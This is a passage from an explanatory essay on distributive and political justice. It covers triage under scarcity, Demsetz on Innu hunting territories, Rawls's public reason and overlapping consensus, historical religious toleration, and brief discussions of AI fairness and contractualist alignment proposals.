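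Suppose thirty people have twenty rations, and each needs a full ration to survive. If they divide the food equally, each gets two-thirds of a ration and everyone dies. Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, gives the same result if we measure people's positions by how much food they get. Hubin's scarcity principle gives full rations to twenty people and nothing to ten. Someone who did not know which of the thirty they would be would presumably prefer a two-in-three chance of survival to certain death. Outside emergencies, Hubin's principle also implies that the world's wealthy owe the poor a great deal as a matter of justice.

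In *Justice Beyond Feasibility*, Grygieńć argues that normal ideas of justice break down under extreme scarcity. Distribution becomes something like triage, the sorting of patients when doctors cannot treat them all, and people have rights only while resources stay above some threshold. In *Material scarcity and scalar justice*, Adams and Mittiga also use triage as their model, but they think justice still applies. In their view, the requirements of equality should gradually loosen as scarcity worsens beyond a certain point, and the consequences of a distribution should count for more.

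This dispute is partly about what to call justice, because a triage protocol is still a common rule that doctors can follow or break. It is harder to say whether people would keep to such a rule. Before the draw, all thirty people have a reason to accept a lottery for the rations, because it gives each of them a better chance. Afterwards, the ten losers have nothing to gain by respecting the result and may fight, so it may have to be enforced.

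Shipwrecks provide evidence for both sides. In 1884, the captain of the English yacht *Mignonette*, adrift in a lifeboat with three crew members, killed the dying cabin boy, and the three survivors ate him. When they got home, many people in the port of Falmouth asked why they had not drawn lots, as the custom of the sea required. The court rejected necessity as a defence and convicted the captain and the mate of murder. Neither the townspeople nor the judges thought hunger had suspended every rule. But accounts of other wrecks suggest that crews often skipped the lottery and ate outsiders first.

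### Scarcity arrives in Labrador

Resources often become scarce gradually, which gives people time to make rules. Demsetz (1967), in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights*, tried to explain when they do so. His theory concerns *externalities*, which are effects on other people that someone has no reason to take into account, such as the loss each extra boat causes to neighbouring villages. He argued that property rights develop when the benefits of making people take such effects into account begin to outweigh the effort and expense of doing so.

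His main example was the Montagnais, now known as the Innu, who hunted beaver around Quebec and in Labrador. Before Europeans came to buy furs, the Montagnais hunted mainly for food and for the few furs their families needed. Every beaver one hunter killed left fewer for the others, but the loss was too small to be worth preventing. The anthropologist Eleanor Leacock found no sign of private hunting land in missionaries' accounts from the 1630s and 1640s. The fur trade then made pelts more valuable and hunting more intense. If a family spared beavers on land open to everyone, other hunters could take them, so families had a reason to claim land and keep others out.

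By the early eighteenth century, hunters near Quebec were dividing up the land, at first only temporarily. A writer in 1723 described them marking trees with their crests. By the middle of the century, the territories were fairly stable. Some families in the region hunted a different quarter of their land each year and kept a central tract in reserve. The rules allowed a starving hunter to eat another's beaver if he left the fur and the tail.

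Demsetz used the same reasoning to explain why peoples of the southwestern plains had no similar territories. The animals there were less valuable to traders and roamed long distances, so dividing up the land would have been harder and less useful.

Historians and anthropologists have disputed the example. Frank Speck, who first described the family territories in 1915, believed that they were older than the fur trade. Leacock and Julian Steward rejected this view, and theirs was dominant by 1970, according to Morantz in *Remembering the Algonquian Family Hunting Territory Debate*. Morantz also notes that Speck's description followed Western ideas about property. Demsetz drew on both Speck and Leacock. If Speck was right about the dates, the fur trade could have strengthened the territories but not created them. Feit (2007), in *Myths of the Ecological Whitemen*, disputes the related claim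 that Algonquian peoples learned conservation from Europeans through the fur trade.

In *Homo Economicus and the Economics of Property Rights*, Milonakis and Meramveliotakis re-examine the Montagnais case and argue that this kind of theory defines property too narrowly to capture its social side. The theory also doesn't explain how people who want a rule come to have one. Everyone may gain from secure boundaries while hoping that somebody else will patrol them, which is the same problem the villages had with paying their warden.

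Even if Demsetz was right about how property rights emerge, this would not make them just. *Between Racially Restrictive Covenants and Indian Beaver Hunting* (Atiram, 2022) challenges his conclusion about efficiency with the history of American property agreements that barred people from buying, renting or occupying homes because of their race. Demsetz's own discussion of slavery raises a similar difficulty, because both slavery and free labor can deal with the externality. He observed that an employer takes the costs of slavery into account if workers own their freedom, but also if the employer owns the workers and can sell them their freedom.

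### Would advanced AI make everything plentiful?

Some writers on the long-term future think advanced AI could end most kinds of scarcity. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world in which machines can do all the necessary work and people have plenty of everything except positional goods. Even then, AI could not put every house on the same stretch of coast or give everyone the highest status.

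Bostrom also says population growth could use up the gains. Expanding into space would delay this but could not prevent it forever. If settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed, the region they had reached would be 8,000 times as large after twenty centuries as after one. A population that doubled every century would grow more than 500,000-fold over those nineteen centuries. Lasting plenty might therefore depend on an agreement to limit population growth, and people disagree deeply about whether anyone may impose such a limit.

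People might also find new uses for whatever they had. The philosopher David Gauthier, whose argument Claassen discusses, thought that a world without scarcity would not be a paradise, because people find fulfilment in overcoming obstacles. If he was right, people whose needs were all met would keep setting new goals, some of which could require enormous resources.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list dividing resources in space among the problems that rapid AI progress could make urgent. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so there would be far more to share than there is now. But MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever could first collect these resources could take most of them before anyone had agreed on rules. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming sovereignty over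 the Moon and other celestial bodies but does not clearly settle who owns what a company extracts there.

Demsetz's theory suggests why the rules are still so thin. Mining an asteroid currently costs more than it would earn, so exclusive rights to one are worth little, as private beaver territories were before the fur trade. If robots made mining cheap, the most convenient places, such as the few sites near the Moon's poles with almost constant sunlight and ice nearby, would become scarce first. States may find it easier to agree on how to share these sites while none of them knows who will get there first, because a state with a clear lead would have less to gain from sharing.

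## What must common rules be like when people disagree about what is good?

Abundant resources would not settle a dispute between people who believe they must build a temple and people who believe they must prevent it. If they live in the same country, they still need common laws, and neither side will accept laws based on the other's idea of God. Late in his career, Rawls concluded that *A Theory of Justice* had not solved this problem. Every citizen in the just society it described accepts the same liberal philosophy, and he came to think that no free society could be like that. *Political Liberalism* (Rawls 2005, first published in 1993) instead asks how people with irreconcilable religious and moral views could all sincerely support one constitutional democracy.

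### Why free people keep disagreeing

A *comprehensive doctrine* is a religious, moral or philosophical view that covers much of what matters in life. Catholicism is one, and so is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being. Rawls thought that people who are free to read, argue and worship as they like will never all share one doctrine. He called the result *reasonable pluralism*, meaning lasting disagreement between comprehensive doctrines held by people who are willing to cooperate on fair terms.

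Selfishness and muddled thinking explain some disagreement, but Rawls wanted to know why honest and careful people disagree. He put it down to the *burdens of judgement*, which are obstacles that people meet even when they reason as well as they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists six of them, which the lake can illustrate:

- Evidence is often complex and conflicting. If catches fall for three years, one biologist may blame the boats and another the cold springs, and the records may fit both explanations.
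- People who agree on what matters may weigh it differently. Two villagers both care about jobs and fish stocks, but only one of them would close the fishery for a year.
- Concepts are vague at the edges. Everyone condemns cruelty to animals, but not everyone thinks it cruel to use live bait.
- Experience shapes judgement. A woman whose father drowned may want boats kept ashore in high winds, while a man who once went hungry may want them to sail.
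- There may be different kinds of reasons on each side. When a boat goes missing in a storm, other sailors owe its crew help, but they also owe their own children a living parent.
- No society has room for every value. A village cannot be both a silent retreat for monks and a busy port.

None of this implies that there is no truth about religion or morality. A Catholic who accepts the burdens of judgement can still believe that her Muslim neighbour is mistaken. She accepts only that he need not be stupid or wicked to disagree with her, and Rawls thought she would then find it unreasonable to suppress his religion by law. Some critics, including Leif Wenar, deny that reasonable people have to accept the burdens, and they seem to be right. A believer may think that anyone who reads scripture honestly will see its truth, and still support religious freedom because she considers forced faith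 worthless.

Rawls also held that a whole society could stay united in one comprehensive doctrine only through the oppressive use of state power. He called this the *fact of oppression*. He thought medieval Europe needed the Inquisition's suppression of heresy to preserve its shared Catholic faith, and that a society united around utilitarianism or the philosophy of Immanuel Kant would need force too.

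Rawls's examples don't fully establish this historical claim. They show that rulers used force to preserve a common faith, but gentler means might have worked. Monasteries keep a common faith without an inquisition, although monks choose to join and most people are born into their society. But Rawls could rely on the weaker claim that nobody knows how to bring a large, free population to a single doctrine. Such a population has to make laws without waiting for agreement on doctrine.

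### Rules that don't rest on one doctrine

People who cannot agree on a doctrine might still agree on principles for their common institutions. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, Rawls (1987) called a set of such principles a *political conception of justice* and gave it three features.

First, it applies to the *basic structure*, which means the major institutions of a society's politics, economy and social life, taken together as a single system. It includes the constitution, the courts, property law, the organisation of the economy and the family. Rawls began here because these institutions affect people's opportunities, and even their ambitions, from birth. The principles do not directly govern the internal life of churches, universities or firms, but they limit it. For example, a church does not have to elect its bishops and may excommunicate heretics, but it may not burn them.

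Second, a political conception is *freestanding*, so people can state and defend it without relying on any comprehensive doctrine, religious or secular. The secular doctrines include Kant's ideal of autonomy and John Stuart Mill's ideal of individuality, which are views about how to live that many religious citizens reject. A freestanding conception is still a moral one. Forst argues in *Political Liberalism: A Kantian View* that it rests on principles of practical reason, and that Rawls therefore stayed closer to Kant than most readers think.

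Third, people build the conception from ideas already in a democracy's public culture, which includes its constitution and the familiar ways of interpreting it. Rawls relied mainly on the ideas that society is a fair system of cooperation and that citizens are free and equal. Citizens are free partly because their legal rights do not depend on their beliefs. When Saul of Tarsus became Paul the Apostle, his deepest aims changed, but a convert like him in a democracy would keep the same vote and property.

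Rawls wanted principles that people could defend on their merits and that put no needless obstacles in the way of any reasonable doctrine. He did not want politicians to survey the existing doctrines and find a compromise between them. He thought this would make the conception of justice "political in the wrong way", since its content would depend on which doctrines happened to have followers. He admitted that his approach might fail, because nothing guarantees that enough citizens will hold doctrines compatible with democracy.

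People of different faiths can share such a conception more easily than people of different societies can. Three villages with separate governments have no common constitution to interpret and perhaps no tradition of treating one another's residents as equals. Rawls therefore held that relations between peoples need their own principles, and he said the same about rules inside associations.

### Reasons that others could accept

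Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, described citizens as reasonable when they offer one another fair terms of cooperation and keep to them, even when they lose something by it, provided the others do so too. Those proposing the terms must also think that others, as free and equal citizens, could at least reasonably accept them without being manipulated or dominated. Rawls called this the *criterion of reciprocity*. A village that threatens its neighbours until they let it have a third boat may be acting rationally, but not reasonably in this sense.

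The reasons given for a common rule must be ones that others can be expected to accept, not just understand. In 1553, Geneva's authorities burned the theologian Michael Servetus for heresy, with the support of the Protestant reformer John Calvin. Rawls remarks that Servetus could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him. But Calvin could hardly have expected him to accept the reason as a free and equal citizen.

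Laws ultimately rest on force, and in a democracy that force belongs to the citizens together. Rawls therefore based the conditions for using it on reciprocity. Under his *liberal principle of legitimacy*, citizens may exercise political power only when they sincerely believe their reasons for doing so are sufficient and reasonably think other citizens might also reasonably accept those reasons. The principle applies to both the constitution and the laws legislators make under it. Citizens may think a legitimate law unwise and vote against it, but they still have a moral duty to accept it.

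*Public reason* is the practice of arguing about fundamental political questions in this way. These questions concern constitutional essentials, such as the right to vote and freedom of conscience, and matters of basic justice, such as the distribution of opportunities and income. Judges, officials and candidates for office have a duty to use public reason. Other citizens fulfil this duty by asking which laws they would support if they were legislators, and by holding officials to the same standard. The duty is moral, not legal, because a law enforcing it would violate freedom of speech.

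Rawls held that preachers, journalists and university lecturers may argue however they like. Officials may quote scripture too, as long as they or their allies give sufficient public reasons "in due course", a condition he called the *proviso*. He thought the American abolitionists and the civil rights movement had met it, because their religious arguments supported equal basic liberties.

Citizens using public reason may appeal to any of a family of liberal conceptions of justice, of which Rawls's own theory is only one. Each conception lists certain basic rights and liberties, gives them special priority over the general good, and requires that everyone have the means to use them.

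### Schools and blasphemy among three faiths

Suppose the three villages merge into one democracy but each keeps its own faith, and 60 per cent of the voters belong to the northern faith. The voters have to decide what the public schools will teach and whether to punish blasphemy.

| Proposed rule | Reason for it | Is this a public reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Northern prayers in every school | God commands them | No, because followers of the other faiths could not accept it as equals |
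| Northern prayers in every school | Children who pray grow up to be more law-abiding | Yes, but the evidence may be weak and the rule restricts religious liberty |
| Lessons in questioning every inherited belief | An unexamined life is a poor one | No, because it relies on an ideal of how to live, though a secular one |
| Lessons on citizens' rights, including the right to leave a faith | Future voters need to know their rights | Yes |
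| Prison for insulting the northern god | Such insults are sinful | No |
| Prison for insulting any of the three gods | Insults lead to riots | Yes, but freedom of speech has special priority |

The northern majority could pass the first rule, but on Rawls's account it would not be legitimate. Northerners can see the problem by imagining a southern majority that gives the same reason for southern prayers.

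The second argument for prayer resembles one Patrick Henry made in 1784–1785, when he wanted Virginia to support an established church. According to Rawls, Henry argued mainly that Christian knowledge corrects people's morals and preserves the peace, not that it is good in itself. James Madison replied that an orderly society did not need an established church, and pointed to Pennsylvania, which had prospered without one. Both men appealed largely to political values, so people of any faith could weigh their arguments, and Henry's can qualify as public reason even though it lost.

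The same is true of the last blasphemy law in the table. Every citizen has an interest in avoiding riots, but this law would silence anyone whose faith requires them to deny the other gods. It would also reward whichever group rioted first. Police protection for speakers and worshippers might keep the peace while restricting liberty less.

Some parents may fear that lessons about rights will lead their children to leave the faith, and they may be right. Rawls asked believers to support a just constitution even if their numbers declined under it, because he saw no other fair way to secure their liberty along with everyone else's.

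Public reason leaves other questions open, such as whether the state should fund religious schools. Supporters can appeal to the equal treatment of families, and opponents to the trust that children build by learning together. Rawls recommended that people on each side of this dispute explain how their own doctrine supports the constitution, since their opponents may have begun to doubt that it does. A northern politician may even argue from southern scripture that southerners can accept religious freedom, provided he admits that he doesn't share their premises. If citizens still disagree, they vote. The result is legitimate, even if mistaken, as long as they sincerely followed public reason.

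### Who counts as reasonable

Rawls classified a doctrine as unreasonable if it could not support a democracy with equal basic liberties. He wrote of such doctrines, "Within political liberalism nothing more need be said." Critics object that this makes his conclusion that all reasonable doctrines support democracy true by definition. For example, a cleric who believes that God wants clerics to rule does not count as a counterexample, because Rawls has already excluded him from the group whose agreement matters.

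But any theory of this kind has to exclude somebody, since a law against murder is still legitimate even if murderers reject it. Rawls also excluded unreasonable people from the test of justification alone. They keep their rights as citizens, and the same principles of toleration apply to their doctrines as to everyone else's.

Gerald Gaus, an American philosopher, proposed a less demanding standard. He asked what real people would accept if they held the beliefs that a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from their own commitments would justify. This includes many people whom Rawls would leave out, some of whom disagree deeply about justice. But the more varied the group, the less likely its members are to find rules they could all accept. Rawls's definition gave him a group with enough in common to argue from. He explains what people who already want to live as equals owe one another,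 but gives the cleric no reason to join them.

In his 1994 review of *Political Liberalism*, Michael Sandel asked how Rawls could side with Abraham Lincoln against Stephen Douglas in their 1858 debates without relying on a comprehensive moral view. Douglas wanted national politics to avoid the moral question of slavery and let each territory decide whether to allow it. Rawls answered that slavery denies people equal basic liberties, so every reasonable political conception condemns it.

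This answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that citizens should build their conception of justice from the existing public culture. A year before the Lincoln–Douglas debates, the Supreme Court had ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. Rawls insisted that a people's actual institutions do not settle what political justice requires. If so, the ideal of free and equal citizens must have some authority that does not depend on the surrounding culture. Rawls could add that Lincoln found this ideal in the Declaration of Independence, but Douglas read it as applying only to white men.

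### Disagreement about justice itself

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice just as they disagree about religion. He used the term *circumstances of politics*, modeled on Rawls's circumstances of justice, for situations in which the members of a group feel they need a common decision but disagree about what it should be. On this view, people need politics because they lack the shared principles that Rawls hoped to find.

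Such disagreement is very old. Knoll, Snyder and Şimşek (2019), in *New Perspectives on Distributive Justice*, recount Aristotle's observation that everyone thought political offices should be given by merit, but each party measured merit differently. Democrats measured it by free status, oligarchs by wealth, aristocrats by virtue and others by noble birth.

The burdens of judgement seem to affect questions of justice as much as religious ones. How much the rich should pay in tax depends on disputed evidence, vague concepts and the relative weight of different values. Gaus argued in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political* that reasonable people disagree about most of politics as well. If reasonable disagreement disqualifies a religious doctrine as a basis for law, it seems to disqualify a liberal theory of justice too.

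Rawls conceded part of this, accepting that the burdens of judgement always limit agreement. This is one reason he allowed for a family of liberal conceptions of justice and for majority voting. Jonathan Quong adds in Rawls's defence that reasonable citizens who disagree about justice still share some premises, such as the freedom and equality of citizens, while people who disagree about salvation may share no such premises. Citizens who disagree about justice can therefore see each other's positions as attempts to answer the same question.

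The lake example shows both the strength and the limits of Quong's reply. Suppose the villages have four, eight and twelve households. One proposal gives each village two boats, and another gives one boat to every four households, so that the villages send one, two and three. Both proposals appeal to equality, and this shared premise makes the dispute intelligible but doesn't resolve it. Each village earns 12 coins under the first proposal, while under the second they earn 6, 12 and 18, which leaves the smallest village worse off than with no agreement.

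Waldron would let the villagers vote, because majority decision gives each person's opinion equal weight. He also wanted legislatures rather than courts to have the last word on rights, whereas Rawls thought majorities must respect certain basic liberties. Voting does not avoid the difficulty entirely, because the villagers must first decide whether each village or each household gets one vote, and they are likely to divide over this question much as they did over the boats.

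### One rule, different reasons

Perhaps people who agree on a rule need not share the same reasons for it. Suppose northerners want to ban fishing one day a week because their scripture demands rest, while southerners want the same ban to honour a spirit who lives in the lake. On the *convergence* view, which Gaus and Kevin Vallier defend, the ban can be publicly justified because each group has a sufficient reason of its own.

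Rawls held a version of the *consensus* view, which requires reasons that everyone can accept as relevant, even if people weigh them differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert supports a law to promote equal opportunity and Betty supports it to protect religious freedom. The law meets Rawls's standard because everyone accepts that both reasons count. The fishing ban does not meet it, since neither group gives the other's reason any weight.

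Convergence lets believers argue from their own beliefs, but it also makes laws easier to block. Because reasons that others don't share can count against a rule as well as for it, one group's religious objection might be enough to rule out a law that everyone else wants. Gaus was willing to accept fewer laws as a result.

Quong objects that northerners cannot sincerely regard the southerners' support as justified if they think there is no spirit in the lake. They could if what counts as a good reason differed from person to person, but that is itself a disputed philosophical theory. Other critics worry about what happens after the rule is passed. If a hungry family asks to fish on the day of rest, a judge who looks for the ban's purpose will find two, and they may support different answers. Citizens may also doubt that people who accept a rule for entirely private reasons will keep respecting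 the constitution.

These problems seem less serious for a limit on boats, which anyone can count, than for a constitution that judges must interpret for centuries. Rawls was concerned mainly with constitutions. He expected citizens to support the shared principles for moral reasons drawn from their own doctrines, an agreement he called an *overlapping consensus*, but he thought the principles also needed a public defence.

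### Public justification and AI systems

*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies these ideas to software that helps decide who gets bail, welfare payments or a loan. Iason Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that principles of justice apply to such systems because they now shape the basic structure of society. In his view, an agency or company that uses one must give reasons that citizens could accept despite their different moral beliefs, and its own private goals are not enough. He also argues that developers should test the systems before use and explain their performance in non-technical language. His argument assumes that citizens share a political standpoint from which to judge the systems, so it faces Waldron's objection, since people who all want parole decisions to be fair may disagree about what fairness requires.

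In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems approximate the agreements that rational, self-interested parties would reach with full information and unlimited time. Working these out exactly would usually take too many resources, so a system would choose among less demanding methods, such as following an existing rule or simulating a negotiation, by weighing each method's expected benefits against the resources it needs. One way to score an agreement is to multiply each party's gain over its baseline. On the lake, the equal limit scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, while giving one village an extra boat scores 6 × 1 × 1 = 6.

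This method does not require the parties to share any reasons, and it rules out agreements based on deception, manipulation or coercion. But the score depends on the baseline, so a village that could earn more without an agreement would get better terms under one. Rawls rejected that kind of advantage when he discussed Matthew's trumpet. The formula would also allow a village to give up some of its religious freedom for a larger share of the fish if everyone gained. Rawls gave the basic liberties priority to rule out such trades.

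## Is a balance of power enough to hold an agreement together?

When the three villages fish their lake year after year, self-interest alone can keep each of them to two boats. Rawls called this sort of agreement a *modus vivendi*, which each side keeps only while the balance of power makes keeping it the best choice. But power shifts. Suppose one village buys a warship that can close the lake to the other two. It could then fish alone with six boats and earn 36 coins instead of 12. If profit was its only reason for respecting the limit, it would no longer have a reason to do so.

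### A treaty and a religious truce

Rawls illustrates the idea with a treaty between two states whose interests conflict. Each state would be wise to make sure that neither can gain by violating the terms and that both know this. Each then keeps the treaty because doing so serves its national interest, which includes its reputation for honouring treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change.

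His other example is sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants, who both believed that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where neither side could win, they might tolerate each other, but either side would have stopped once it became dominant.

An overlapping consensus, by contrast, rests on each side's own moral reasons. Rawls imagines three groups who all support a democratic constitution. The first belongs to a religion that teaches that faith must be free, and the second follows the philosophy of Kant or Mill. The third has no complete system, but thinks that political values such as equal liberty normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. Each group would still support the constitution even if its members came to outnumber the others, which is how Rawls distinguishes a consensus from a truce.

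Rawls's test is hard to apply in advance, because a minority that needs toleration has every reason to claim to believe in it. He did not require everyone to pass, however. He thought a few small groups with grudging attitudes would do little harm if most citizens expected power to stay with people who supported the principles for their own sake. He was unsure about utilitarians, who might favour restricting some people's liberty if this increased total welfare.

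### How a truce might become a consensus

Rawls describes three stages by which the first kind of agreement could turn into the second. People begin with a modus vivendi, as when Europeans reluctantly accepted toleration after the Reformation because the alternative was endless civil war.

They then reach a *constitutional consensus*, in which they accept certain political rights and democratic procedures as matters of principle, not only as a way to keep the peace. Rawls thought this could happen because most people's doctrines are loose. A farmer who goes to church every Sunday, for example, may never have asked whether her faith supports, permits or forbids equal rights for heretics. She can therefore come to value those rights because they take the most dangerous questions off the political agenda, can be applied without elaborate calculations, and encourage a habit of compromise. If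 she later notices a conflict with her religion, she may revise her religious views instead of giving up the rights.

This stage also depends on the reciprocity that Rawls expected of reasonable citizens. People begin to trust others when they see them deliberately doing their part, and that trust grows as cooperation continues to succeed. Rawls suggested that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to believe that people one has long cooperated with on fair terms are damned.

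A constitutional consensus is still shallow and narrow. It covers only voting, political speech and other parts of the democratic process, and people need not agree on why citizens deserve these rights. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls argued that ordinary politics pushes people toward a deeper and broader consensus. A party that wants a majority must develop reasons that voters outside its own faith can accept. Citizens also face disputes that voting procedures cannot settle, such as how far freedom of conscience extends or what the poor need to take part in public life. As they work out common answers, they may arrive at an overlapping consensus.

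The philosopher Kurt Baier, from whom Rawls took the idea of a constitutional consensus, doubted that the last stage was necessary. He argued in 1989 that Americans agreed on procedures for making and interpreting law, and that this was enough for stability. Rawls's reply has some force when a court must decide what a right means, since judges who agree only on the wording of a constitution have little to guide them. But a country may remain stable for a long time despite such disputes.

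### Toleration in France and England

In *Establishing Toleration*, Dees (1999) compares Rawls's story with two settlements that followed religious wars. In 1598, King Henri IV of France issued the Edict of Nantes to end nearly four decades of fighting between Catholics and Huguenots, the French Protestants. He allowed the Huguenots to worship in most places where they were already established, gave them special courts for disputes with Catholics, and paid for Protestant garrisons in key cities. Neither side trusted the other, but both had some trust that Henri, a former Protestant leader who had converted to Catholicism, would punish whoever broke the peace.

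A Catholic fanatic assassinated Henri in 1610. The Huguenots began to fear that the new government would let Catholics attack them, and many supported an aristocratic revolt. After Louis XIII marched an army into the largely Protestant territory of Béarn in 1620, the Huguenots launched a full-scale rebellion. By 1629 they had lost their garrisons, and in 1685 Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism.

The years of peace had not produced the trust that Rawls's story would lead us to expect. According to Dees, this was because each side still thought it had a religious duty to win control of the whole country. He ranks the possible outcomes for either side from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

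| Who accepts toleration as good in itself? | France in 1600 | A prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other side | 1 | 1 |
| Neither side | 2 | 3 |
| Both sides | 3 | 2 |
| Only one's own side | 4 | 4 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would want a deeper toleration and need only assurance that the other would go along. But the French preferred a truce that left them free to hope for victory. No court or garrison could change that preference, so Dees concludes that they needed something like a conversion, a change of values that argument alone could not bring about.

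France is an imperfect test of Rawls's theory, because he was describing what happens after people adopt liberal institutions. Henri gave the Huguenots power as a group but did not give everyone equal rights. But Dees doubts democracy would have helped, since the Catholic majority might have voted for harsher restrictions.

English history supports Rawls better. Under the Toleration Act of 1689, most Protestants outside the Church of England could worship freely, though they could not hold office unless they took part in Anglican services. Towards the end of Queen Anne's reign (1702–1714), opponents of these Protestants won a majority in Parliament. They closed loopholes in the law but did not repeal the Act, so toleration survived a shift in power of the kind Rawls had in mind. Parliament gave Catholics more freedom in 1791 and full political rights in 1829.

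Dees argues that democracy, trade and individual freedom helped toleration spread in England only once many people already accepted it. By themselves, they could have the opposite effect. In the segregated American South, for example, a white restaurant owner who served Black customers would lose white ones. Dees gives more weight to circumstances particular to England, where the kings supported toleration, there were many small sects, and Protestants of all kinds feared Catholic France. England's Protestants therefore learned to tolerate one another partly by uniting against Catholics.

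The Catholic Church later changed its position. In a 1998 letter, Rawls named Catholicism since the Second Vatican Council (1962–1965) as a religion that can support constitutional democracy even though it is not liberal. The council declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom, including in Catholic countries. As a result, Spain's Catholic dictatorship gave Protestants more freedom in 1967, although it had the power to go on restricting them. This is strong evidence that a church can revise its doctrine and keep to the revision where it dominates.

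Rawls needed to show only that an overlapping consensus is a real possibility, and he acknowledged that reaching one would take generations and good luck. These cases are enough to show that possibility. But the cases don't show that a truce normally develops into something better, so the Huguenots had good reason to keep their garrisons.

### The case for settling for peace

Some philosophers think Rawls was wrong to treat a modus vivendi as second best. The British philosopher John Gray defended the idea of a modus vivendi in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). As Ferrara recounts, Gray distinguishes liberalism that prescribes one regime for everyone from liberalism that seeks peace between different ways of life. He associates the first with Locke, Kant and Rawls, and the second with Hobbes, Hume and Isaiah Berlin. People can pursue peaceful coexistence under many kinds of regime, including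 some that are not liberal.

Gray's main argument is that human goods conflict and no common scale can rank them. A life of adventure and a life of devotion to one's family may both be good, but nobody can fully live both. He thinks the same is true of liberties. A newspaper's freedom to publish may conflict with a person's privacy, and people with different ideas of a good life will balance them differently. If so, Rawls could not draw up a list of basic liberties without taking sides in the disputes he hoped to avoid. Gray would not accept a regime that practises slavery or torture, but above that minimum he thinks people should look for terms they can live with.

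Sala (2018), in *Introduction*, explains that for Rawls, a modus vivendi may be the only way for people he calls unreasonable to live in a liberal society, since they do not share its moral foundations. The cleric who wants clerics to rule would have to obey a constitution even though nobody had to justify it to him. A defender of modus vivendi could negotiate with him and ask only that he keep the peace. The political theorist John Horton adds that people usually accept such settlements for a mix of reasons, including prudence, habit and moral belief. If he is right, few real agreements fit neatly into either of Rawls's categories.

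Some settlements of this kind have also lasted a long time. The Ottoman Empire let Christian and Jewish communities, known as *millets*, run their own affairs for nearly 500 years. But Dees points out that the system was peaceful only as long as these communities accepted a lower status than Muslims. When they questioned this status, they lost much of their toleration.

A balance of power may be more secure when there are many groups. Voltaire joked that two religions in England would have cut each other's throats, but there were thirty and they lived in peace. A small change can put one of two similarly sized groups in control, but when there are thirty, no group has much hope of dominating the rest, so each has a lasting interest in toleration. Rawls was therefore too quick to assume that an agreement based on interests must be fragile.

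Defenders of modus vivendi have a harder time saying which terms people can live with. If two villages bar the third from the lake, the third may give in because it would lose a war. Someone who values only peace has no grounds to object to this arrangement. Gray could extend his minimum standards to rule it out, but he would then need a moral argument that the two stronger villages might reject. His position still has an advantage over Rawls's, because people are more likely to agree on a short list of evils than on a full conception of justice.

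### Rawls's law for peoples

States have less in common than the citizens of one country do, and no world government stands above them. Rawls did not want one, because he agreed with Kant that a world state would either be a tyranny or suffer constant civil conflict. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he set out principles for how separate societies should deal with one another.

The parties are *peoples*, which Rawls distinguishes from states. Political writers usually describe states as pursuing power and wealth and claiming a right to go to war for their interests. A people has its own government and a sense of belonging together, and it is willing to offer other peoples fair terms. Some peoples are liberal democracies. Others, which Rawls calls *decent*, are not democracies, but they respect basic human rights, consult the different groups in society and do not attack their neighbours. His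 imaginary example, Kazanistan, reserves high office for Muslims but lets people of other faiths worship freely.

Rawls uses the original position again, with one representative for each people. The representatives do not know how large, populous, powerful or rich their own people is. They agree that peoples are free, equal and independent, and that they should keep treaties, stay out of one another's affairs, honour human rights, fight only in self-defence and observe limits on how they fight. These are mostly familiar principles of international law.

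The peoples would also set up cooperative organisations. Rawls suggests one to keep trade fair, a bank from which peoples can borrow, and a confederation resembling the United Nations. If these organisations led to an unjustified division of benefits between peoples, the peoples would have to correct it.

Rawls hoped that peoples, like citizens, would come to trust one another as they kept to these principles, and he contrasted this with stability that comes only from a balance of forces. But he still relied on a balance of forces against aggressive governments, which he called outlaw states, and thought that peoples would need to keep some nuclear weapons to deter them. He also asked less of peoples than of citizens. A country like Kazanistan would be a member in good standing, although its constitution would be unjust by the standards he applied to democracies. To this extent, he accepted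 Gray's view that different regimes can live together on decent terms.

### Help with a limit

Rawls's list of principles includes a duty to assist peoples whose circumstances prevent them from having a just or decent government. Kamminga cites the view that this duty is Rawls's greatest departure from current international law. The duty ends once a society can run its own affairs justly or decently, even if it is still much poorer than the peoples who assisted it.

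Rawls defended this limit with an example. Two countries begin with the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save, while the other prefers a slower, more pastoral life. Some decades later, the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to benefit the second, because both were free and made their own choices. A global version of the difference principle would keep requiring transfers with no end point. *Global Justice* (2003), a set of course notes on his theory, relates this to his view that individuals belong to separate peoples with a claim to govern themselves, and are not directly members of one world society.

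The example is persuasive if everyone who bears the cost made the choice. But a child born in the pastoral country did not vote on its savings rate fifty years earlier. Rawls could reply that children in any self-governing society inherit the results of earlier decisions. Within a single country, however, he would not have accepted that as a reason to leave poor children with worse opportunities.

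The example also leaves out how countries affect one another. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge objects that the present world order does not give people from different countries roughly equal influence over international decisions, or give equally talented people similar chances of a good education and career. In *"Assisting" the Global Poor* (2004), he argues that rich countries make a serious error when they treat poverty mainly as a question of how much to give away. If trade rules help to keep people poor, those people have a claim to better rules as well as assistance.

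Others accept a limit on assistance but think Rawls set it too low. *Global justice without end?* argues that a society could count as decent while securing only a right to subsistence, and that assistance should continue until the society respects the right to an adequate standard of living.

### What creates duties of equality?

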